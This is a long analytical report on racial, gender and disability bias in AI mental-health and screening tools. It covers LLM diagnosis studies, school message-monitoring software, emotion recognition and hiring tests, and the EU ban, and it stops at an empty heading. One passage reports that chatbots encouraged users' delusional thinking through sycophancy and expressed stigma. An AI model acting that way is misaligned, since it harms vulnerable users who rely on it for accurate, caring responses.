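McCalla and colleagues conclude that Black patients were "over 6 times more likely" than White patients to receive a depression diagnosis, and that Latine patients were over nine times more likely. Those figures are odds ratios, which exaggerate the difference when an outcome is common. The diagnosis was given to 62% of Black patients and 25% of White patients, so Black patients were 2.5 times as likely to receive it. Latine patients were 2.9 times as likely as White patients.

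The average for Black patients also combines opposite results for men and women. The models diagnosed depression more often in Black women than in White women, but less often in Black men than in White men, so the racial gap that the paper emphasises exists only among women. None of the ten models diagnosed depression in a White woman in 720 answers. All the depression diagnoses among White patients therefore went to men, about half of whom received one. In the analysis that separates the genders, Black men had about half the odds of a depression diagnosis that White men had. That would mean roughly a third of Black men and nine in ten Black women received the diagnosis.

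Zero out of 720 is strange, because the models often disagreed with one another. One model diagnosed depression in 62% of all ambiguous cases but never in a White woman. This may be a real and extreme bias, or the program that assembled the vignettes may have given some groups a different clinical description by mistake. The vignettes are public, so other researchers can check.

It is also unclear which patients the models misdiagnosed. McCalla and colleagues intended the ambiguous cases to point mainly to anorexia, but the patient in the example they print has low appetite, social withdrawal and flat mood after a stressful event. The patient denies being preoccupied with food or weight, and a body image assessment finds nothing unusual. Depression seems at least as good a diagnosis for that patient as anorexia, so the models may have misdiagnosed the White and Asian patients they diagnosed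 with anorexia.

Asking for one diagnosis makes small differences in a model's assessments look large. A model that rates depression at 51% for one patient and 49% for another will name it every time for the first and never for the second. McCalla and colleagues acknowledge that this format may amplify the effect. The effect still matters in practice because some intake and triage software requires a single category. The narrow confidence intervals are less trustworthy because all the ambiguous answers concern only three clinical descriptions.

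A language model can recommend different treatment when the patient's identity changes, even if its diagnosis stays the same. In *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025), Bouguettaya and colleagues gave four models ten psychiatric cases covering five diagnoses. The models were versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini available by mid-2025 and a medical model based on Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Each case left out the patient's race, implied it or stated that the patient was African American.

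A clinical neuropsychologist and a social psychologist rated the bias in each answer from 0 to 3. *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias*, a summary of the study, reports that most diagnoses scored 1.5 or below, but the models were more likely to propose inferior treatment when a case stated or implied race. This suggests that deleting the word "Black" from a prompt will not always remove the effect. The study had only ten cases and two raters, which is enough to identify a problem but not to estimate how common it is.

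Liu and colleagues tested three Chinese models on 19 cases of physical complaints such as chest pain and headache. In 11 of them, changing the patient's identity significantly altered how high the models ranked the diagnosis that experts preferred. The models consistently ranked it higher for patients with health insurance, but no other group had a consistent advantage. Differences between groups were clearer in the models' advice on where to treat patients, as they more often referred ethnic minority, low-income and uninsured patients to another hospital.

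Most of these studies didn't give the same cases to clinicians, so they can't show whether a model is more or less biased than the clinician it would advise. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* (2025) tested both, but varied the patient's history of trauma rather than their identity. In its cases of obsessive-compulsive disorder, the models rated the correct diagnosis as more likely than the professionals did. Versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude from 2025 or earlier also chose the correct diagnosis every time. A version of Llama from the same period chose it only 62.5% of the time in the obsessive-compulsive case. It otherwise chose post-traumatic stress disorder, and only when the patient had experienced sexual trauma.

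### Models that have since changed

McCalla and colleagues tested eight models in October 2025 and two in February 2026. The oldest was GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, and the newest included Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025. They wanted models that the public and low-budget clinics used. They left out GPT-5, which was already available, because they had built their software for earlier versions. The results may not hold for the models people use in late 2026.

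Greater capability alone does not seem to remove the bias. In McCalla's study, the odds ratio for depression in Black compared with White patients was 2.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. It was 11.7 for Mistral Large, the more capable of the two Mistral models tested. The exact version is unknown because the researchers used an address that always leads to the latest release.

Changing versions also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Anthropic withdrew both Claude versions before McCalla and colleagues could run a final check on them. If a patient complains about advice from a withdrawn model, it may be impossible to run the same prompt on it again. A hospital would need to keep the prompt, reply and model version for every case, and repeat its vignette tests whenever the version changes.

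*PsychBench* (Keough, 2026) tested four newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7, both from late 2025. It had the models invent 28,800 psychiatric patients, rather than make diagnoses, and compared these patients with large American health surveys. The individual patients were plausible, but as a group they misrepresented the populations they were supposed to come from and varied less than real people do. Vignette studies may have the same problem, since language models wrote Levartovsky's cases and helped draft McCalla's.

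### Stigma in a chatbot's replies

A person's diagnosis can itself lead to worse treatment. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Chancellor and colleagues, 2025) describes several experiments on whether language models could work as therapists. The models, including GPT-4o, expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions, so someone who tells a chatbot about a diagnosis to get better advice may receive a more prejudiced reply.

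The models also responded badly to some serious symptoms. They encouraged delusional thinking, probably because language models tend to agree with the user, which is called sycophancy. A clinical tool that did this would miss a symptom by treating it as an ordinary belief. Moore and colleagues found these problems in larger and newer models as well as older ones, though the newest dated from early 2025.

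Moore and colleagues conclude that language models should not replace therapists, partly because therapy depends on a relationship with someone who has an identity and something at stake. That argument would apply even to a chatbot that expressed no stigma. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that the models of the time were unsafe for some patients. Developers could in principle fix those faults. Moore and colleagues also discuss other roles for language models in therapy. If a model assisted a clinician, the clinician could at least catch a bad reply.

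### Real interviews instead of vignettes

Evidence from real patients is more reassuring about race. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on interviews with 373 people aged 12 to 30, some of whom had mild psychotic symptoms that put them at high risk of psychosis. The models read transcripts of the first half hour and used written rules to score up to 15 kinds of symptom. Zhu and colleagues compared these scores with those of trained researchers, so they could measure errors as well as differences.

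The best model, Llama 3.3 70B from 2024, had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 58% for high-risk status. It missed few high-risk people but wrongly flagged 42% of visits by people not at high risk. In a clinic where one person in ten was at high risk, only about one in five of those flagged would be at high risk.

The table gives the model's sensitivity for individual symptoms in several groups, compared with a reference group.

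| Group | Reference group | Difference in sensitivity, percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | White | 1 (−9 to 11) |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | White | 8 (−15 to 25) |
| Women | Men | 2 (−6 to 10) |
| Non-binary people | Men | 10 (−2 to 21) |
| Under 18 | 18 and over | 16 (10 to 23) |

False positive rates also differed by no more than two points between ethnic groups. Zhu and colleagues describe the disparities as minimal across most groups, but the intervals are too wide to rule out substantial gaps. They also call the age differences small, although the 16-point gap is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The model identified symptoms in non-binary participants 18 points more often than in men, but only about 16 participants were non-binary.

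McCalla's team also tested Llama 3.3 70B, as one of ten models, and it diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in White ones. The difference in method may explain why ethnicity mattered less in the interviews. Zhu and colleagues gave the model scoring rules and told it to rely on explicit evidence, while McCalla's team asked for a one-line diagnosis of an ambiguous case that opened with the patient's race. People being interviewed about strange experiences also have little reason to mention their race. The interview results are encouraging for carefully designed tools, but they are weak evidence of what happens when a clinician types a quick question into a chatbot.

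Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers' scores may also be biased, which would make a model with the same bias look fair. They examined the 15 scores on which the model and the researchers disagreed most. In about half, the model had treated an unusual but normal experience as a symptom. For example, a person who is being bullied could get a high score for suspiciousness. Such errors would most affect people with good reason to be mistrustful, even if nothing in the model's input showed which group they belonged to.

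Interview location made a larger difference than ethnicity. Sensitivity was 38 points lower in Hartford than in Melbourne, with a confidence interval from 11 to 66. Interviewers may ask questions differently at each site.

Few studies of mental health prediction look for such gaps at all. Bleuze, Fort and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, reviewed 201 studies published from 2019 to 2024, most of them about text classifiers for depression. They looked for discussion of bias or clinical usefulness at five stages:

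1. choosing the problem
2. collecting the data
3. defining the outcome
4. developing the model
5. planning for its use

| What the studies contained | Number of 201 |
|---|---|
| Mentioned bias or clinical usefulness at any stage | 164 |
| Did so at three or more stages | 41 |
| Did so at all five stages | 5 |
| Raised fairness between groups | 5 |
| Reported any demographic information | 43 |
| Reported race, ethnicity or cultural background | 11 |
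| Stated that trained clinicians supplied the labels | 17 |

An author could meet the standard for a mention with one sentence about limitations. Most studies did not report who was in the data, so they could not have compared racial groups. The review excludes studies based only on invented patients, so it leaves out most vignette experiments. As far as Bleuze and colleagues could tell, none of the systems was in routine use in mental health care.

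### A chatbot for self-referral in England

One chatbot in routine use may have helped minority groups get care. NHS Talking Therapies, the English health service's programme for anxiety and depression, lets people refer themselves for treatment. Limbic, a London company, makes a chatbot that guides them through the process on a service's website. Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues evaluated it in 2024 with data from 129,400 patients at 28 services. Half of the services used the chatbot, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*.

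Referrals rose by 15% at services with the chatbot and by 6% at the others. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI* reports larger increases among minority groups, of 39% for Asian patients, 40% for Black patients and 179% for non-binary patients. Patients' comments suggested two reasons: no human was involved, and the chatbot helped people realise they needed treatment. The first is plausible because fear of stigma and distrust of professionals keep some people away from services, as The Mental Elf, a website that appraises mental health research, points out.

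The study was observational, and services that chose to adopt the chatbot may also have been trying harder to reach minority groups in other ways. All six authors worked for Limbic, and one also had a post at University College London. The 179% increase in referrals probably started from a small number of people. A referral is only a request for help, so the increase doesn't show that these patients received treatment or recovered.

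The result is compatible with the vignette experiments because the chatbot does a different task. It collects the information a service needs, including answers to the PHQ-9 and an anxiety questionnaire, and attaches it to the patient's health record. Staff therefore see answers that the patient gave to a chatbot, perhaps because no human was there. A tool that makes it easier to ask for help can reach people whom clinicians would otherwise never see, including some whose illness a diagnostic model would assess incorrectly.

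## School software that scans pupils' messages for self-harm

Many American schools use software that looks for signs of distress in what pupils write on school laptops and accounts. Unlike users of the Limbic chatbot, who were seeking treatment, these pupils have not asked for help. One vendor, Gaggle, monitors about six million pupils in roughly 1,500 school districts, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press. A competitor, GoGuardian, sells a similar product called Beacon. RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) attributes the demand to rising youth suicide and a shortage of school psychologists and counsellors.

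### From message to alert

Gaggle's software scans what pupils type or search for on a school laptop at any hour, and on their own devices when they log in to a school account. If it detects possible signs of self-harm, suicide, bullying or violence, the alert passes through several people:

1. A Gaggle employee looks at a screenshot of the text.
2. If the employee thinks it might be serious, the company alerts the school, and phones if the danger seems imminent.
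3. School staff decide whether to speak to the pupil and the parents. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, said the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases.
4. If nobody at the school answers an urgent call, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the pupil.

Not every product has a human reviewer. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) found that, of 14 company websites, ten advertised flagging by AI but only six advertised a human review team. A GoGuardian (2021) product sheet listed human review as an optional extra for Beacon.

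The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, surveyed teachers for *Hidden Harms* (2022). Among those whose schools monitored pupils outside school hours, 37% said that the police received after-hours alerts directly. A police officer may therefore be the first person to respond when a child writes about suicide at night.

### What the alerts turn out to be

Companies rarely publish their false alarm rates, so most of the figures come from school districts. The Lawrence and Polk County figures below are from Lurye (2025), *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, and the others are from Bryan and Lurye.

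| District | Period | Gaggle alerts | Further detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Staff judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues |
| Vancouver, Washington | One year | About nearly 2,200 pupils | About 10% of all pupils |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | One school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 for suicide, 168 for harassment |
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases |

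In Lawrence, staff thought a little over a third of the alerts raised a real concern. This rate isn't comparable with the much lower one for the veterans' suicide score, because the Lawrence alerts also covered matters such as nudity, and staff could count an alert as justified whether or not the pupil would have come to harm. Nobody counted the pupils in danger whom the software missed, so its sensitivity is unknown.

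More than 200 of the false alarms in Lawrence came from homework. One pupil said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also flagged a photography class's pictures as nudity and deleted them from the pupils' school accounts. Copies on the pupils' own devices showed that the pictures contained no nudity. In Vancouver, it flagged an essay about the importance of consent and a short story with a mildly violent scene. Gaggle's reviewers are supposed to remove such mistakes, but they see a screenshot and don't know the pupil or the assignment.

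Some staff don't mind false alarms, including a Vancouver counsellor who told Bryan and Lurye that false alarms give her a reason to meet pupils she doesn't know. That is reasonable if an alert leads only to a conversation, but an alert in Tennessee led to a 13-year-old girl's arrest. Her friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, and she replied in a school chat with a joke about killing Mexicans. Her mother says the context showed that it was not a threat. The girl spent the night in a cell, and a court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. State law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so better software could have prevented the arrest only by not flagging the joke. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended.

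In Polk County, Florida, about one alert in seven led to an involuntary hospitalisation case under a state law that permits compulsory mental health evaluation. Some of these cases may have saved a child's life, but an attorney at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember such evaluations as traumatic. The district has not published how many were necessary.

### Private writing in school files

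When reporters asked Vancouver's school district what kinds of writing set off alerts, it accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 documents with pupils' names on them. The pupils had written about depression, heartbreak, addiction and eating disorders, and anyone with the links could read the documents without a password. Gaggle now requires a login to view screenshots more than 72 hours old. It says emergency contacts need to open new alerts quickly on their phones, which is plausible, but it means anyone with the link can still read the newer screenshots.

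At least six of the Vancouver pupils had written about being gay or transgender or about struggling with their gender, which potentially outed them to school staff. A correct alert can also out a pupil. An advocate told the school board in Durham, North Carolina, that a self-harm alert had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. Another Durham pupil wrote about something private for an assignment after a teacher promised confidentiality, and Gaggle alerted school officials. The teacher didn't know the school was testing the software. Most staff found it helpful, but in 2023 the board voted to stop using it.

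Monitoring software can flag what pupils type even if they delete it. At a school in West Palm Beach, Florida, two pupils typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it. According to another pupil, a program called Lightspeed Alert detected the text, and staff took the two pupils away about five minutes later.

### Which pupils are affected most

Whether a pupil's messages are monitored depends heavily on whose device they use. In a survey reported in *Hand in Hand*, a CDT report (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), 90% of teachers at schools that monitor said the monitoring covered school devices, and 29% said it covered pupils' own. Pupils who have only a school laptop are therefore less able to write in private than those who have their own.

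Nonprofit groups argued in a letter that this monitoring exposes poorer pupils and pupils of colour to more discipline and police contact (*Nonprofit Groups Say ED Must Address Inequitable Harms*, THE Journal, 2022). That is plausible, but the survey reported by Education Week (2022) did not count alerts by income or race. Extra monitoring could benefit poorer pupils if it brought them more help. In the survey, however, 78% of teachers at monitored schools said the software had identified pupils for discipline, and only 54% said it had connected pupils with a counsellor, therapist or social worker.

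Some direct evidence points to a disparity for LGBTQ+ pupils. CDT's *Hidden Harms* brief on LGBTQ+ students (2022) reports that 29% of them said monitoring had outed them or someone they knew, compared with 13% of all pupils in the main survey. These percentages do not measure how often pupils are outed. If monitoring outs one pupil in a school of 1,000 and 129 others know that pupil, 13% of the school can truthfully answer yes. LGBTQ+ pupils probably also know more people who could be outed, which would widen the gap between the two figures. LGBTQ+ pupils were also more likely than other pupils to report discipline or police contact. Their higher rates of depression and suicidal thoughts might justify more calls from a counsellor, but not more punishment.

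Pupils with disabilities also reported more discipline as a result of monitoring, according to LAist, a Los Angeles news site. Education Week (2023) reported that special education teachers were more likely than other teachers to know of a pupil whom the police had contacted after a flag. But that pupil may not have been disabled, so this is weaker evidence than the pupils' own reports.

Researchers have argued, but not shown, that monitoring software is less accurate for pupils who write in dialect or a second language. O'Daffer and Bloss suggest that algorithmic bias may put marginalised pupils at higher risk of being flagged, but they studied company websites, not alerts. The software could also miss pupils who need help. Rai and colleagues' models predicted depression less well from Black users' Facebook posts, and a school tool with the same weakness would miss Black pupils in distress.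 *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* reports that Bark, another monitoring company, evaluated content in English and Spanish, so a distressed child writing in Vietnamese might not have set off an alert. A district could test for such gaps by recording the home language of each pupil it flags and of each pupil it later learns was in danger.

### Whether monitoring saves lives

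Schools that use the software describe crises they would otherwise have missed. Littleton, a Colorado district that lost six pupils to suicide in four years, pays a full-time employee to investigate alerts, according to EdTech Magazine's *How Digital Monitoring Became One School District’s Warning System* (2025). Officials in Lawrence say Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that an average of two pupils a year died by suicide in Neosho, Missouri, before the district adopted Beacon, and that none did in the following four years.

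These accounts are good evidence that alerts sometimes lead staff to a child in trouble, but much weaker evidence that the software prevents deaths. Districts often buy it after several suicides, when the number would probably fall anyway, and they tend to hire staff and train teachers at the same time.

The companies' own totals are less credible. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group critical of the software. That is about 1,000 a year. At the general population's suicide rate of about one in 10,000 a year, there would be 600 deaths a year among the six million pupils Gaggle monitors, and the rate among children is lower. Unless most of the lives were saved from other dangers, Gaggle is claiming to have prevented more suicides than would normally occur among those pupils. GoGuardian advertises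 an estimated 18,623 pupils "prevented from physical harm", but it bases this figure on alerts sent to schools, not on what happened to the pupils.

*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compares youth suicide rates in 65 American counties with sustained Beacon use and 1,236 other counties. The two groups had similar rates before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The difference remained after adjustment for demographics and region. The study may not be independent, since GoGuardian (2025) writes "We analyzed" when describing it.

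The size of the effect is also a reason for doubt. A county's rate includes young people whose schools did not use Beacon. If half of a county's young people were at Beacon schools, the software would have had to prevent about 53% of suicides among them to lower the county's rate by 26.4%. Counties that bought and kept Beacon may also have had more money for counsellors. The study includes the caveat that "causal inferences are limited". The Bark study does not settle the matter either, because it predicted severe alerts from Bark's own software.

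A trial could give a much better answer. Among districts that want the software, researchers could randomly choose which get it first and compare suicides in the two groups until the rest get it. Detecting a 25% reduction would take about 2.2 million pupils in each group for a year, even at the general population's suicide rate and before allowing for differences between districts. Gaggle alone monitors six million. Self-harm treated in hospital is more common than suicide, so a trial that counted it could be smaller.

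To show a net benefit, the trial would also have to count police contacts, compulsory evaluations and pupils outed to their families. It should include a third group of districts that spend the same amount on staff instead. Vancouver's three-year contract cost $328,036, about as much as one extra counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote a 2023 RAND study of the software, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention if a school has too few counsellors to respond.

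### Consent on a compulsory laptop

Children have to go to school, and many schools require them to use a school laptop, so they can't opt out of scanning as easily as an adult can usually leave a phone-sensing study. Tim Reiland, a parent in Owasso, was concerned about privacy and asked whether his daughter could bring her own laptop, but the district refused. Even where schools allow pupils to bring their own laptops, only families who can afford one can opt out.

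The Children's Internet Protection Act requires schools that receive certain federal funds to monitor minors' online activity. Lightspeed told Teen Vogue, in an article the Knight Institute republished, that the Act requires schools to monitor activity on their devices. But the Act also states that it does not require tracking the internet use of any identifiable person, so it doesn't oblige a school to keep a file of named pupils' private writing.

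Parents normally consent on behalf of young children, but many do not know that their child's school monitors pupils. Laird and colleagues found that 89% of teachers and 87% of pupils said their school monitored pupils' activity, compared with 50% of parents. A parent's consent also does little to protect a teenager who is hiding something from that parent. One of the Vancouver alerts came from a gay teenager's online diary about homophobic parents.

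Patterson argues that school computers are not the place for "open free expression", since a school could be liable if it ignored a threat. This is a fair rule for pupils who have another device, but it leaves those who don't with nowhere private to look for help online. Reiland's daughter stopped looking up anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period.

Telling pupils about monitoring has mixed effects on detection. The Vancouver counsellor said pupils find workarounds once they know the software is flagging them, so it will miss more pupils. But a pupil in the Seattle area who was possibly being trafficked wrote messages for staff to find, knowing that they were reading. RAND recommends telling pupils and families about the software and any right to opt out, according to K-12 Dive. *Children Are Not the Enemy* (2026) objects that such technologies often put adult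 control ahead of children's participation in designing them. Schools could at least let older pupils help decide when staff tell parents, and whom staff should call first if home is not safe.

### The Lawrence lawsuit

In August 2025, nine current and former students sued the Lawrence school district. They claim Gaggle's scanning violated their rights to free speech and freedom from unreasonable searches, as well as a Kansas law that protects student publications. Several were journalists on the school paper. Administrators had agreed to exempt student journalists from monitoring, but the plaintiffs say the district never honoured the agreement.

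The district asked the court to dismiss many of the claims, arguing in part that it had stopped using Gaggle. Its lawyers did not mention that it had switched to a similar product, ManagedMethods, until reporters asked, according to The Lawrence Times' *Students allege open records violations in amended lawsuit*. The district also argues that the material Gaggle flagged was not protected speech, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents*.

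Student journalists then requested the contracts and internal messages about the switch, and waited months. A federal judge found that the district had broken the state's open records law and had not acted in good faith. In July 2026, she ordered it to pay more than $113,000 in legal costs (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*). That ruling covers only the records. A jury is due to consider the monitoring itself in January 2027.

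## Emotion recognition at work and the European ban

Emotion recognition software analyses signals such as a frown, a raised voice or a faster heartbeat. People have much less control over these than over the words they type, which school monitoring software analyses. In 2021 the free-expression group Article 19 reported that two Chinese companies, Taigusys and EmoKit, claimed their software could also identify conditions including autism, schizophrenia and depression from tiny facial movements.

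Since February 2025 the European Union has banned most emotion recognition at work and in education. The ban does not cover personality tests, which can also mark down an applicant who is autistic or depressed.

### From a face to an emotion

A typical program finds the face in an image and measures movements such as a lowered brow. It then picks the emotion whose training examples look most similar. Voice programs do the same with pitch, loudness and speed. Wearables measure heart rate and sweating, which rise with excitement as well as fear.

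The labels in emotion recognition datasets usually come from actors told to look angry, or from people who looked at a photograph and named an emotion. A program can match these labels almost perfectly and still be wrong about what people feel.

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) set out the main scientific objection in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of research on facial movements. They found that expressions of the same emotion vary with the person, culture and situation, and that one expression can accompany several emotions. Angry people scowl more often than chance, but less than a third of the time. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a headache.

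Developers reply that a program can do better by combining several signals with context. The invented example below shows how much context can help. It assumes that people scowl 30% of the time when they are angry and 5% of the time when they are not, and that the software detects every scowl.

| Of 1,000 moments | Ordinary work | Just after a customer has shouted |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 100 | 500 |
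| Angry and scowling | 30 | 150 |
| Scowling but not angry | 45 | 25 |
| Scowls that indicate anger | 40% | 86% |
| Angry moments missed | 70% | 70% |

Context more than doubles the positive predictive value because anger is more common after an insult, but it doesn't help detect angry people who don't scowl. A second signal, such as the voice, could detect some of them, but it helps less if both signals fail for the same people. For example, someone with severe depression may have both a still face and a flat voice.

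Language models are good at using context. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people in the studies that introduced the tests. But what most people would feel in a situation may not be what a particular employee feels, and an employer who acts on the typical reaction will be wrong about anyone who reacts differently.

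Errors can also differ by race. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Rhue ran two commercial programs on official photographs of professional basketball players. Face++ gave two players almost identical smile scores, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100, but rated the Black player's expression as 27% angry and the white player's as 0.13%. On average, it rated Black players about twice as angry as white players. Microsoft's program rated Black players as more contemptuous than white players, but only when their expressions were ambiguous, and the gap disappeared as smiles widened. A Black employee would therefore have had to smile more broadly than a white colleague to get the same rating. These are old products, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its emotion feature.

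Emotion recognition software may misread autistic people for a different reason. *Facial Expression Production in Autism* (Trevisan, Hoskyn and Birmingham, 2018) combined earlier studies and found that autistic people make facial expressions less often and for less time than others. A program trained on non-autistic people's faces might rate an interested autistic employee as bored, though the review did not test any software.

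### How a trait score can mark down an applicant

Hiring software can penalise such differences without scoring visual cues. Aon, one of the largest sellers of hiring tests, scores personality instead. It markets its video interview tool as avoiding bias because the tool does not score visual cues, a technology Aon considers not advanced enough.

In May 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate the company. Its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) focuses on ADEPT-15, a personality test that scores 15 traits. Applicants see two statements at a time, pick the one they agree with more and rate how strongly they agree. They can't skip a pair or agree with both statements. An algorithm uses their answers to choose the next pair.

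The ACLU argues that several traits are close to the opposite of a diagnosis.

| Trait | What it measures | Overlap alleged by the ACLU |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Emotional intelligence | Autism (differences in social communication) |
| Liveliness | How outgoing, energetic and socially confident someone is | Autism (the same differences) |
| Flexibility | How adaptable and open-minded someone is | Autism (reliance on routine) |
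| Positivity | How happy, optimistic and resilient someone is | Depression and anxiety |
| Composure | How calm and relaxed someone is | Depression and anxiety |

Some of the statements also resemble clinical questions. An autistic applicant represented by the ACLU recalled one about difficulty telling how someone feels from their face. The Autism Spectrum Quotient, a screening questionnaire, has a similar item about how easily people can read thoughts and feelings from a face.

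Suppose an employer sets a minimum Positivity score that rejects 20% of applicants without depression, and applicants with depression score one standard deviation lower on average. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the employer rejects 56% of applicants with depression. Each score may describe the applicant accurately on the day of the test, but the employer would be wrong to conclude from a low score that the applicant would do the job badly, especially if they have recovered by the time they would start.

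The ACLU has only indirect evidence that this happens. It cites a meta-analysis in which autistic people scored higher on neuroticism and lower on the other four traits of a standard personality model. Aon derived ten of its 15 traits from that model, but the ACLU has no ADEPT-15 scores from autistic or depressed people. The ACLU also argues that the adaptive algorithm may push these applicants towards extreme scores by showing them more extreme statements. That is doubtful, because adaptive tests use such statements to measure people at the ends of the scale more precisely.

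The complaint is stronger on reliability. Aon gave the test to the same people twice, two weeks apart, and for 10 of the 15 traits the correlation between the two scores was below 0.7. On its own blog, Aon advises employers not to buy tests below that figure. Awareness, the trait closest to autism, had the lowest correlation, at 0.44. At that level, about a third of the people who score in the top half on the first test would score in the bottom half two weeks later.

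Aon's video tool, vidAssess-AI, adds another source of error because it transcribes an applicant's spoken answers before a language model marks phrases as positive or negative signs of the ADEPT-15 traits. IBM supplied the transcription, and a 2020 study found that an IBM speech recogniser made about twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers. The ACLU acknowledges that Aon may have used a different version from the one tested.

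The complaint does cite measured differences between racial groups for Aon's cognitive tests. On one of them, a memory game called gridChallenge, Black test-takers scored an average of 0.48 standard deviations below white test-takers. Aon's marketing mentions a company that screened out 62% of applicants. If an employer used gridChallenge alone and screened out the same share of white applicants, it would pass 38% of them and about 22% of Black applicants, again assuming bell curves of equal width. US regulators treat a pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as a sign of discrimination, and here the Black pass rate would be less than three-fifths of the white rate.

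### Aon's reply and the lawsuits

Aon told Legal Dive that its assessments follow industry best practice and official guidelines, and that clients use them alongside "other screenings and reviews". A low score does less harm if a person also considers the application. But ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024) notes that employers can use the combined scores to rank candidates, and Aon advertises the tests as a way to screen people out before anyone reads their résumés.

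Aon also says it designed ADEPT-15 to have minimal differences by disability. In 166 pages of technical documentation, the ACLU found only one step towards this, a review by outside lawyers, and the examples given were words such as "seeing" and "hearing". Aon's marketing cites a case in which candidates who reported disabilities passed at a similar rate to others. This is weak evidence about autism or depression, because it covers all kinds of disability and many applicants would not disclose a psychiatric diagnosis to an employer.

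The FTC has announced no action against Aon. The ACLU also filed discrimination charges with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) in late 2023 for an autistic, biracial applicant. Jones's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), which seems to continue the same dispute, names Aon and MarketStar, a sales company that used Aon's tests. The EEOC had dismissed Jones's charge and notified him of his right to sue, which does not decide whether anyone discriminated. No ruling on the merits has been reported.

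The lawsuit has weaknesses. It says that Aon's manuals "conclusively demonstrate" differences linked to mental illness, but also that Aon has never studied the effect on applicants with autism, depression or anxiety. It applies the four-fifths rule to average scores, although the rule concerns pass rates. Jones also appears to have been interviewed after taking the tests rather than being rejected automatically, so he would have to show that his scores influenced the final decision, which would be hard without the employer's records.

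Other cases may settle whether the seller of a test is responsible for its effects. According to HR Dive, a federal judge refused in June 2026 to dismiss a disability claim against Workday, which sells applicant-screening software. In October the ACLU (2026) asked California to investigate Criteria Corporation over Emotify, a test in which applicants match facial expressions to emotions. Emotify does not analyse the applicant's own face, but Barrett and colleagues' objection still applies. If a scowl can accompany several emotions, an applicant can lose marks for a reasonable answer. The ACLU also says the task closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism.

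### What the European ban covers

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions. The Act's preamble gives reasons similar to those of Barrett and colleagues, including that expressions vary between cultures and situations. It also cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers, a reason that would still apply if the software became accurate.

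The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They set four conditions, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains, and the ban applies only if all four are met:

1. Someone sells the system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system infers emotions.
3. It does so in a workplace or an educational institution.
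4. It has no medical or safety purpose.

The guidelines extend the ban to recruitment and probation, so applicants have the same protection as employees, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. Employers may use software to detect that someone is smiling, but not to infer that they are happy. Pain and tiredness do not count as emotions, so employers may use software that warns a driver who is falling asleep.

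The guidelines also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists inference from written text among the uses that remain legal. The ban therefore prevents an employer from inferring sadness from an employee's typing rhythm, but not from the content of their messages. A European school could scan pupils' messages for distress without breaching the ban, though data protection law would still apply.

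This exception is hard to justify on accuracy grounds. Rai and colleagues found that written markers of depression in White Facebook users did not work for Black users, which is the same kind of variation the Act's preamble criticises. The exception probably also covers vidAssess-AI, which scores a transcript for personality traits.

### Three cases near the boundary

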